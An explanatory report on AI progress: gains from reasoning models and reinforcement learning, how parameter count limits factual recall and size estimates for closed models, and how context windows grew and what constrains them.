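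Tools extend what a model can do with the same weights. The model can multiply large numbers by writing a line of code instead of working out the answer token by token. Ordinary software runs the code, and the result goes into the context window. The model can also run a program it wrote, read the error message and try again. Most of the added computation comes from the extra tokens, since the model must process every search result and error message it receives.

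OpenAI's "Pro" models, which spend more compute on each question than the standard versions, give a rough idea of how much extra inference compute helps a model that already reasons at length. At launch, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 and $120 for GPT-5 Pro. On Epoch AI's index, o3-pro scores 0.4 points above o3, GPT-5 Pro 0.3 above GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 Pro 3.0 above GPT-5.5. A difference of 0.3 points is far too small to measure reliably, and even 3 points is less than three months of progress at the recent pace of frontier models. The first thousands of tokens of reasoning seem to raise scores much more than later ones, at least on the benchmarks in the index.

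### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published the sizes of its models, so its V3 and R1 allow a comparison that OpenAI's models don't. Both have 671 billion parameters and the same architecture. DeepSeek built R1 from V3's pretrained weights and released it in January 2025, less than a month after V3. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7.

The extra training took little compute. DeepSeek later put the total for R1 at about 147,000 GPU hours, around 5% of the 2.8 million it had used to train V3. That figure excludes experiments and failed runs, and R1 also takes more compute to use because its answers are much longer.

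Long reasoning accounts for only part of the 6.6-point gap. In March 2025, DeepSeek updated V3 with better post-training, and the new version scored 137.1 without a separate reasoning phase. The original V3 was trained on answers from an early R1 model, so reinforcement learning had probably already raised its score somewhat.

DeepSeek kept the same parameter count for the rest of the year. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scores 146.5, which is 13.4 points above the original V3 and close to a full year of progress at the frontier. Not all of the gain came from reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek also pretrained the model on about 6% more text and changed the attention step.

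Two other open-weight pairs show similar gaps. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The version that answers directly scores 139.0, and the one that reasons at length scores 144.8. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scores 140.6, and Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later at the same size, scores 146.1. All three gaps are about half the gap between GPT-4o and o1. A likely reason is that the direct versions had already gone through a good deal of reinforcement learning or had learned from reasoning models.

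### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but it scores 150 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so the compute comparison depends on outside estimates.

Epoch AI offered an explanation in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Before reasoning models, developers used little compute for post-training compared with pretraining. OpenAI then found that an extra unit of compute improved a model more in post-training than in pretraining. It could have post-trained a model as large as GPT-4.5, but every answer the model generated during training and every experiment would have taken more compute. With competitors close behind, OpenAI chose a smaller model and scaled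 up its post-training. Total compute fell because reinforcement learning also needs suitable problems and many trial runs, so OpenAI could not scale post-training enough in the time available to offset the smaller pretraining run.

Epoch AI expected the focus on scaling post-training to be temporary. Once post-training takes up a large share of the budget, a developer can't keep multiplying it without raising the total budget, and pretraining becomes worth scaling again. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 is consistent with that prediction.

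The hardware needed to serve users may also have limited model size. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argued that OpenAI did not yet have enough of Nvidia's NVL72 systems, which link 72 chips closely enough to serve very large models efficiently. OpenAI would therefore have to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its main model until mid to late 2026, or restrict a larger one by price or usage limits. This account fits OpenAI's earlier price for GPT-4.5 of $150 per million output tokens, fifteen times that of GPT-5. The two explanations are compatible because a shortage of serving hardware makes post-training a small model more attractive.

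### Faster growth since the first reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

To get these rates, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to reasoning models and another to non-reasoning models, using only those that had the highest score of their kind on release. The 13 reasoning models run from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the 10 non-reasoning models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Reasoning models also started higher. In mid-September 2024, their line was at about 137.5 and the other at about 132.7, a gap equal to roughly nine months of growth at the slower rate. Growth has continued since the period Epoch AI fitted. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra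 leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, a level the reasoning line would reach in September 2026 if extended.

The change in slope doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused all of the acceleration. Developers were also improving their data and spending more on compute. Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the steeper line also reflects other progress since then. The date of the break is uncertain too. Epoch AI's earlier analysis put it in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, while METR's time horizons began growing faster in October 2024.

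Looking at developers separately strengthens the case for reinforcement learning. A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread by a pseudonymous forum user, argues that the 2024 speed-up was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up only in late 2025. The comment suggests that each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic started later.

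Epoch AI's scores roughly support this timing. Anthropic's best score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 150.0 in November 2025, or 14 points a year, and then to 162.5 in June 2026, or 23 points a year. The second rate covers only about six months and three or four releases. It could also be explained by AI helping Anthropic's researchers work faster by late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, each company moves to a faster rate only once, and a forecaster shouldn't expect it to happen again.

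### Capability at fixed perplexity

Comparing pairs of models shows that capability can rise while loss stays the same, but it doesn't show how much of overall progress happens that way. Ivanov estimated that share for open-weight models, whose perplexity anyone can measure, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026).

The sample was every reasoning model with an ECI score and an available pretrained version, apart from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the researcher's machine. That left 19 models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured how well each pretrained version predicted web pages, code and other text, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted the results for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a linear formula:

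ECI = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The coefficient c estimates that a model is 6.9 points more capable than one with the same perplexity released a year earlier (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so capability at fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. The choice of test text made little difference to the results. This weakens one criticism of OpenAI's loss series, that testing on code makes recent models look better than they are because developers now train them on more code.

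The study covers only nineteen models, and the newer ones tend to have lower perplexity, so it is hard to separate the effects of time and perplexity. Growth at fixed perplexity includes the effects of distillation from stronger models and better fine-tuning data as well as reinforcement learning. Ivanov says the result may not carry over to closed models, particularly if a cap on perplexity led developers to focus entirely on post-training.

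Comparisons of closed models suggest faster growth at fixed loss than Ivanov's 6.9 points a year. On Epoch AI's index, the rate was about 20 points a year from GPT-4o to o3, 18 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5, and 17 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In each pair, the earlier model answered directly and the later one reasons, whereas every model in Ivanov's sample already reasoned. His estimate therefore leaves out the initial gain from adding reasoning, and is probably the better guide to progress after it.

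### Does reinforcement learning only draw out what the model already knows?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) argues that pretraining sets a ceiling on these gains. Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test with 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher before reinforcement learning than after it.

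Suppose a pretrained model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero, because correct answers to B were too rare to reinforce. The average single-attempt score rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the original model almost always solves both problems, while the trained one solves only A. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation from a stronger model did widen that range.

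Other researchers have questioned the measure because it counts lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing has a 23% chance of producing the right one in 256 attempts. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used another model to check the reasoning and counted only answers reached by sound steps. On AIME problems, the trained model then stayed ahead of the pretrained one however many attempts they allowed. But guessing can't explain all of the original result. Yue and colleagues had read some of the pretrained models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning for most of those problems. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

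Another reply is that the training runs in the study were too short and too narrow. *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had, and it improved most where the starting model was weakest. This is good evidence that the ceiling is not absolute. It is weaker evidence about how far reinforcement learning alone can take a frontier model, because the model was so small and had already learned from a much larger reasoning model.

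The distinction between finding old solutions more reliably and learning new ones matters less for long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 100-step job about once in 38,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its reliability to 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. In Yue and colleagues' sense, the model could already do the job before this training, but it succeeded too rarely to be useful. Their critique is therefore more useful as a warning about where the gains come from than as a reason to discount them. If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities that pretraining supplied, a better pretrained model should gain more from it.

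### Whether larger models gain more

Reinforcement learning may help larger pretrained models more, because they can learn from harder problems if they start with a higher success rate. A model learns from a group of answers only if at least one is correct. With 16 answers per problem, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time produces a correct answer in only 1.6% of groups. A model that succeeds 5% of the time does so in 56% of groups, so it learns from the same problem 35 times as often.

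Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested this directly, in a study that used over 400,000 GPU hours. They found that accuracy during reinforcement learning follows an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting accuracy, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the level where the curve flattens. C_mid is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If R₀ is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1, accuracy reaches 40% at C_mid and 56% at nine times that compute. Many changes to the training recipe altered B or C_mid but barely moved A. A larger model raised A. A sparse Llama 4 model with 17 billion active parameters and 109 billion in total passed the final accuracy of a dense 8-billion-parameter model using one sixth of the reinforcement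 learning compute.

Guo and colleagues ran large-scale reinforcement learning on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 71.0% for the larger R1-Zero. Training the same Qwen model on answers written by R1 instead brought it to 72.6%. The smaller model could evidently reach this score but did not do so through reinforcement learning alone, so the larger model was useful even to someone who only wanted to run the smaller one. However, the Qwen model and the pretrained model behind R1-Zero differ in more than size, and a better training process soon produced a higher score at 32 billion parameters. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, scored 79.5%, close to R1's 79.8%.

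Across the three open-weight pairs on Epoch AI's index, the gain from the direct version to the reasoning version does not grow with total parameter count. The gain is 5.7 points for Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, 6.6 for DeepSeek's models with 671 billion, and 5.5 for Kimi K2 with 1 trillion. Three pairs from developers with different methods are too few to show whether size affects the gain, and the differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Khatri and colleagues' controlled comparison is stronger evidence that size helps, but their larger model had only about a tenth of Kimi K2's parameters. Whether reinforcement learning would gain as much from an increase from 1 trillion parameters to 3 trillion is still an open question.

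## What parameter counts do indicate: stored facts

Long reasoning does little to help a model recall obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a paper by Bojie Li of the startup Pine AI, compared 30 models with and without it on a test of factual knowledge. Reasoning raised the average score by only 2.3 percentage points and made no difference on the most obscure questions. A model can work out the product of two large numbers, but the year a small museum opened has to be in its weights or in a text it can look up. The number of weights limits how many such facts a model can store.

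### Why arbitrary facts take up parameters

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a museum could have opened in any of 500 years, its opening year contains about 9 bits of information (log₂ 500). General knowledge might narrow the range a little, since few museums opened as early as 1550, but no rule gives the exact year.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a short proof that storing such facts requires a minimum number of parameters. A network with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) possible settings, and each setting produces one fixed set of answers. K questions with V possible answers each have V^K possible sets of answers. A network that can store any of these sets needs at least as many settings as there are sets, so:

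b × W ≥ K × log₂ V

Storing the opening years of a million museums takes about 9 million bits. At 16 bits per parameter, a network needs at least 560,000 parameters to hold them. Better training can't lower this minimum, and in practice networks need several times more.

### How many bits a parameter holds

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information models store by training them on short biographies of invented people. The models had 1 million to 500 million parameters. Each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer were random, so no detail helped to predict another. With gender, these details come to 47.6 bits per person. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated how much each model had stored from its losses on the names and details.

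When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their width or depth, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. After some further training, the models could answer questions about the people those facts described, which shows they had learned more than the wording.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random sequences of 64 tokens instead. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits, or 704 bits per sequence. A model can predict random tokens better than chance only if it has memorised them, so its predictions show how many bits it has stored. As the researchers added sequences, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million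 parameters held about 25 million bits, or 36,000 sequences. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

These constants depend on the material and the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in an experiment with random labels. All the models were tiny by current standards, so applying the results to frontier models is an extrapolation.

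The table shows what a model with 8 billion parameters could hold if it stored nothing else. It leaves out the space needed for the names of the people and museums.

| Bits per parameter | Total storage | Biographies of 47.6 bits | Opening years of 9 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 billion bits | 168 million | 0.9 billion |
| 2 | 16 billion bits | 336 million | 1.8 billion |
| 3.6 | 28.8 billion bits | 605 million | 3.2 billion |

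Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, at 2 bits per parameter, which is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined. Real models of that size recall far less, partly because they also have to store grammar and skills, and because many facts appear only a few times in their training text. Junk text reduces storage further. When it made up seven eighths of the training tokens, storage of useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a marker, such as the website's name, before each useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

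*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) counted the facts a model could reproduce with at least 95% accuracy. Bojie Li cites its estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested how rounding the weights or dividing the model into experts affects storage. Rounding to 8 bits lost almost nothing, but rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. This is a much bigger loss than 4-bit models usually show on benchmarks, perhaps because these models already held as many facts as they could. A dense model stored only 1.3 times as much as a mixture-of-experts model that had the same total number of parameters but used 8.8% of them per token.

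### Recall as a measure of size

If a model's size limits how many facts it can recall, then testing its recall should give an estimate of its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many require a fact from Wikidata, such as when an institution opened, and 345 require a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Bojie Li sorted the questions into tiers using six models of increasing ability, from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question is in tier 3 if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not.

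The revised version of the paper drops 89 faulty questions and averages the share of correct answers over the tiers. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. The published results imply roughly this line:

accuracy in % = 24 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

A model with 10 billion parameters should score about 40%, and one with 1 trillion about 72%. The fit is close, with an R² of 0.91. If a model's size is unknown, the fitted line can be used to estimate it from the model's score. The 90% prediction band runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate. It is this wide because small differences in accuracy correspond to large differences in size, with five more percentage points doubling the estimate.

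Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted recall better than active parameters, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range lowers the R². But Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiment also suggests that idle experts store facts.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar pattern with a different test. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated service to check whether the works existed. The logarithm of model size explained 79% of the variation in the average quality of the references among 16 dense models, and 71% among a larger sample of 28 models, counting the total parameters of sparse ones. Recall was also better on topics that people have written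 more about. By their fitted formula, a tenfold increase in parameters improves recall about as much as a 1,600-fold increase in the number of papers on the topic.

Newer models do not store noticeably more facts than older ones of the same size. Bojie Li found that, across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33), whereas the Densing Law would predict 1.29. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, did rise by about 2 points a month at a fixed size. A recent small model can therefore match an older large one in reasoning and still recall far fewer obscure facts.

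### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The first version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that spread widely on social media. Two outside researchers then reran the code and found two serious problems.

One was in the scoring, where each wrong answer lost a point, so a model that guessed badly could get a negative score in a tier. According to the paper, negative scores counted in full, but the code raised them to zero. This mostly inflated the scores of small models, which tend to guess at hard questions instead of declining to answer. The line relating accuracy to size was therefore too flat, and using it to estimate size from accuracy made the best models look too large. Ten extra points of accuracy multiplied the estimated size by 4.8 when negative scores were raised to zero and by 2.3 when they counted in full.

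The other problem was flawed questions. The researchers flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, most of them among the harder ones. Some were about a scientist who shared a name with other scientists, so an answer that was correct for one of the others counted as an error.

Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The researchers warned against treating this as the true size. They took the sixfold drop as evidence that the method was too sensitive to choices in the analysis.

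Bojie Li agreed in a reply, explaining that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days and had released them knowing that the work was premature. He also tried other combinations of penalty, floor and reference models, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Two of the combinations fit models of known size well, with R² values of 0.92 and 0.88, but one gave an estimate of 8.3 trillion and the other 3.1 trillion. He concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

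The revised *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* credits the check and removes the penalty for wrong answers, so the floor no longer has an effect. It now gives ranges with its central estimates, which are about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 (1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 (1.1 to 11.2 trillion). These are still extrapolations, because the largest model used to fit the line had 1.6 trillion parameters. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3, which has a known size of 2.8 trillion parameters and could be used to test the line beyond that point.

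Refusals also cause errors in the estimates, because a declined question scores the same as a wrong answer. The revised paper estimates Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.6 trillion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, but Opus 4.8 declines to answer much more often. In the fifth tier, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. The estimate for a model that often declines is therefore better read as a lower bound.

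### Checking the estimates against other methods

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimated model size using well-known texts instead of obscure facts. Nikolić gave each model a few words from works such as *Alice in Wonderland* and had it predict the next one. Larger models get more of these words right, and a curve based on 37 texts fitted 19 dense models with an R² of 0.95.

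It works less well for sparse models, so Nikolić reports only lower bounds for closed ones. On 16 open-weight sparse models, the bounds were all correct but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. The lower bound is 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. Both are consistent with Bojie Li's much higher central estimates of 1.6 trillion and 1.1 trillion.

GPT-4o's score of 65.4% on Bojie Li's questions corresponds to about 390 billion parameters, with a range from roughly 120 billion to 1.3 trillion. Nikolić's lower bound is 111 billion, and Erdil estimated 200 billion from price and speed. The three results are compatible and support the view that GPT-4o was far smaller than GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters, but they leave its actual size uncertain.

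### Comparisons within a family

Among the later Llama models, larger ones recall more, just as the larger original LLaMA models scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Of the references that Smith and colleagues collected, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 30% fully correct, compared with 63% for the 70-billion model and 72% for the 405-billion model. The largest model also recalled less famous papers, with a median of 806 citations among those it cited correctly, compared with 2,419 for the smallest model.

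Size explained 74 to 94% of the variation within each model family that Smith and colleagues tested. But models of the same size with different training differed by as much as 0.23 on their 0-to-1 quality scale. A buyer can therefore expect the larger of two models in the same family to recall more, but should be less confident when comparing models from different developers.

Ordinary benchmarks may understate how much more a larger model has stored than a smaller one from the same family. In an example from Allen-Zhu and Li, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 63.6% on a test of world knowledge, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 48.9%. The 30% higher score does not mean the larger model held only 30% more knowledge, because much of what it added may have been obscure facts that the test did not cover.

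### Do more parameters raise the ceiling?

Moonshot AI justified Kimi K3's size by claiming that more parameters raise a model's ceiling. The Chinchilla formula supports this for loss, because it includes a penalty that only more parameters can reduce. With the published constants, the formula gives a loss of 1.82 for a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, while a model with 8 billion parameters can never get below about 1.87, however much data it is trained on.

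In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied what smaller models fail to learn. They trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with new tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks.

Experiments with simpler networks suggested why. The researchers withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time, then showed it again. Small networks learned a little at each appearance, but training on common tasks overwrote it before the next one. Larger networks had enough capacity to learn the common tasks thoroughly, after which those tasks changed the weights only slightly. The larger networks therefore kept what they had learned about the rare task and could build on it.

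This is good evidence for a ceiling, but the ceiling depends on the training data as well as on size. The small networks were capable of performing the rare tasks but didn't learn them from that mixture of data. A developer could show such a task more often or teach it in post-training, but the limit on arbitrary facts would remain, because a full model can store a new one only by losing something else. The largest language model in the study had only 4 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much K3 gained from growing beyond 1 trillion.

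### Looking facts up instead

Building a larger model is an expensive way to get rare facts. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 for references on climate change and 0.43 for references on preventing school dropout in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. For subjects this obscure, they recommend retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's context window.

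Retrieval can make even a very small model useful. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a Spanish-language cybersecurity model with 42 million parameters that learns to query databases of software flaws instead of memorising their contents. Its developers consider this worthwhile when facts change faster than anyone can retrain the model, a few tools cover most questions, and mistakes have serious consequences. *T1* (2025) proves that a model checking sums without a tool must memorise an amount of information that grows with the cube of the range of numbers, while a model with a suitable tool needs to memorise none.

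Storing facts in the weights still has advantages. At 2 bits per parameter, a museum's opening year takes up about five parameters. Looking it up in a page of 1,000 tokens takes a model with 8 billion parameters about 16 trillion FLOP each time, by the 2N rule. It therefore makes sense to store facts that a model uses constantly and retrieve those it rarely uses. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, notes, however, that facts in the weights are harder to trace to a source or delete.

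Retrieval also fails if the model ignores what it finds. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026), three of the weaker models almost never deferred to an external tool, even when this made their answers less accurate. Retrieval can't help, either, if the model doesn't recognise that there is something to look up. A model that has stored nothing about a dangerous drug interaction may approve a prescription without searching for it.

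## How context windows grew and what limits them

A model's context window has to hold the documents it looks up, its own reasoning, and the earlier parts of a conversation. GPT-3's window had room for about 1,500 words in 2020, while those of the leading models in late 2026 have room for about 750,000. Almost all of that growth came between 2023 and 2025, and it is weaker evidence of improved capability than its size might suggest.

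### The record since 2020

| Model | Date | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 2,048 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 8,000 or 32,000 |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | July 2023 | 100,000 |
| Claude 2.1 (Anthropic) | November 2023 | 200,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | May 2024 | 2 million |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | 10 million |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 1 million |
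| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 400,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 | 1 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 1 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 1.05 million |

The figures for Claude 2 through GPT-4.1 come from Epoch AI, and the GPT-5.2 figure comes from eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. The figures for the three newest models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, LLM Reference's *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic* and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*.

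OpenAI's recent context window figures include the model's output. GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1.05 million tokens, but the input can be at most 922,000 because OpenAI reserves 128,000 for the output.

In 2024, Google had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a context window of 10 million tokens but, as Epoch AI notes, chose not to release it because it cost too much to run.

### Epoch AI's trend and the plateau

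In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that the longest context windows were growing about 30-fold a year. It took 123 models released since May 2023, selected those whose windows were among the ten longest at release, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length. The 90% interval for the growth rate is 10-fold to 50-fold a year, and the line accounts for 76% of the variation.

The selection rule probably makes the line too steep. Because the data start in May 2023, the first ten models all count among the ten longest, including Llama 2 70B and a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, each with only 4,000 tokens. By late February 2025, a window of 1 million tokens was no longer enough to qualify. The record itself grew more slowly, rising 100-fold from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, or about 14-fold a year.

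Epoch AI's trend fit two years of data well, but growth since then has been far below even the bottom of its interval. OpenAI's longest window rose from 32,000 tokens in June 2023, near the start of the data, to 1.05 million in November 2026, or about 2.8-fold a year. At 30-fold a year, GPT-6.2 Astra would have a window of 3.7 billion tokens, and at 10-fold it would have 86 million.

Google's flagship has a shorter window in 2026 than in 2024, and OpenAI went from 1 million tokens with GPT-4.1 to 400,000 with GPT-5.2 before returning to about 1 million. Anthropic had offered 200,000 since late 2023 and later increased this for some models. It lists 1 million for Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and about 200,000 for its other models of the time. Most of the recent growth has therefore come from other developers catching up with a length Google reached in 2024.

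Longer windows would still be useful, despite the plateau. A million tokens is enough for ten copies of the first Harry Potter book, but Epoch AI calculates that it covers only about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, at two images a second and 250 tokens per image. An agent that learned a job by watching someone do it for a week would need a much longer window or some other kind of memory. Developers have not offered such a window partly because processing and storing that many tokens is expensive.

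### Why long inputs take so much arithmetic

In each attention step, the model computes three vectors for every token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to that point. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding token's value the model adds to the result. Each layer runs many copies of this step in parallel, called heads.

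The first token has one comparison, the second has two, and so on, so a text of n tokens requires n(n + 1)/2 comparisons per head. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons, and a text of 1 million tokens takes about 500 billion, or about a million times as many for a text a thousand times longer.

As with GPT-3, this matters little for short texts. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the comparisons and the weighted sums that follow them add the following compute per token, averaged over the text:

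attention compute per token ≈ 2 × layers × tokens in the text × attention width

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and an attention width of 8,192. Apart from attention over the context, its arithmetic takes 140 billion FLOP per token by the 2N rule (two FLOP per parameter).

| Length of text (tokens) | Attention (FLOP) | Everything else (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
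| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

The last row is hypothetical, because the model accepts only about 128,000 tokens. At about 107,000 tokens, attention takes as much compute as everything else combined. Going from 10,000 tokens to 100,000 raises total compute about 18-fold, and going from 100,000 to 1 million raises it another 54-fold. For a model like this one, windows of up to about 100,000 tokens needed fairly modest compute, but the demand rose steeply for much longer ones.

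### The key-value cache

Long texts also take up a lot of memory. When the model writes a new token, it needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Recomputing them each time would be extremely wasteful, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

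For each token, Llama 3.1 70B stores a key and a value, each 128 numbers long, for 8 key-value heads in each of its 80 layers. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, this takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes per token. A million tokens would fill about 328 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes that the model's weights take up.

A server needs only one copy of the weights for all its users, but it needs a separate cache for each user. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. After loading the weights, it has room for about 300 users with 10,000 tokens each, or three with 1 million each. Serving many users at once makes these models affordable to run, but very long texts largely prevent it.

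The cache also slows down generating text, because the chips must read all of it for each new token. Even with eight H200 chips sharing the work, reading a 328-gigabyte cache takes about 9 milliseconds for each user, while reading the weights, which all users share, takes about 4 milliseconds.

### Stretching a window after pretraining

A model can't simply accept longer texts than those its developer trained it on, because of how it tracks word order. Attention on its own treats text as an unordered collection of tokens. Most current models add the order with rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a query with a key, the rotations affect the result only through the difference between their angles, which depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

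The pairs rotate at different speeds. In the original design, with 128 numbers per head, the fastest pair turns by about 57° per token, and the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to make a full turn. If a model is trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair never turns by more than 27°. At a distance of 32,768 tokens it would turn by 217°, an angle that never came up in training, and the model's predictions would become unreliable.

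The simplest remedy is to divide every position by eight, so that token 32,768 gets the angle that token 4,096 used to have. Neighbouring tokens are then only an eighth of a step apart, so the model needs brief further training to adapt. In 2023, researchers at Meta extended LLaMA models from 2,048 tokens to 32,768 this way, with no more than 1,000 training steps. Later methods mostly reduce the speed of the slow pairs and leave the fast ones nearly unchanged, which helps the model keep neighbouring tokens in order.

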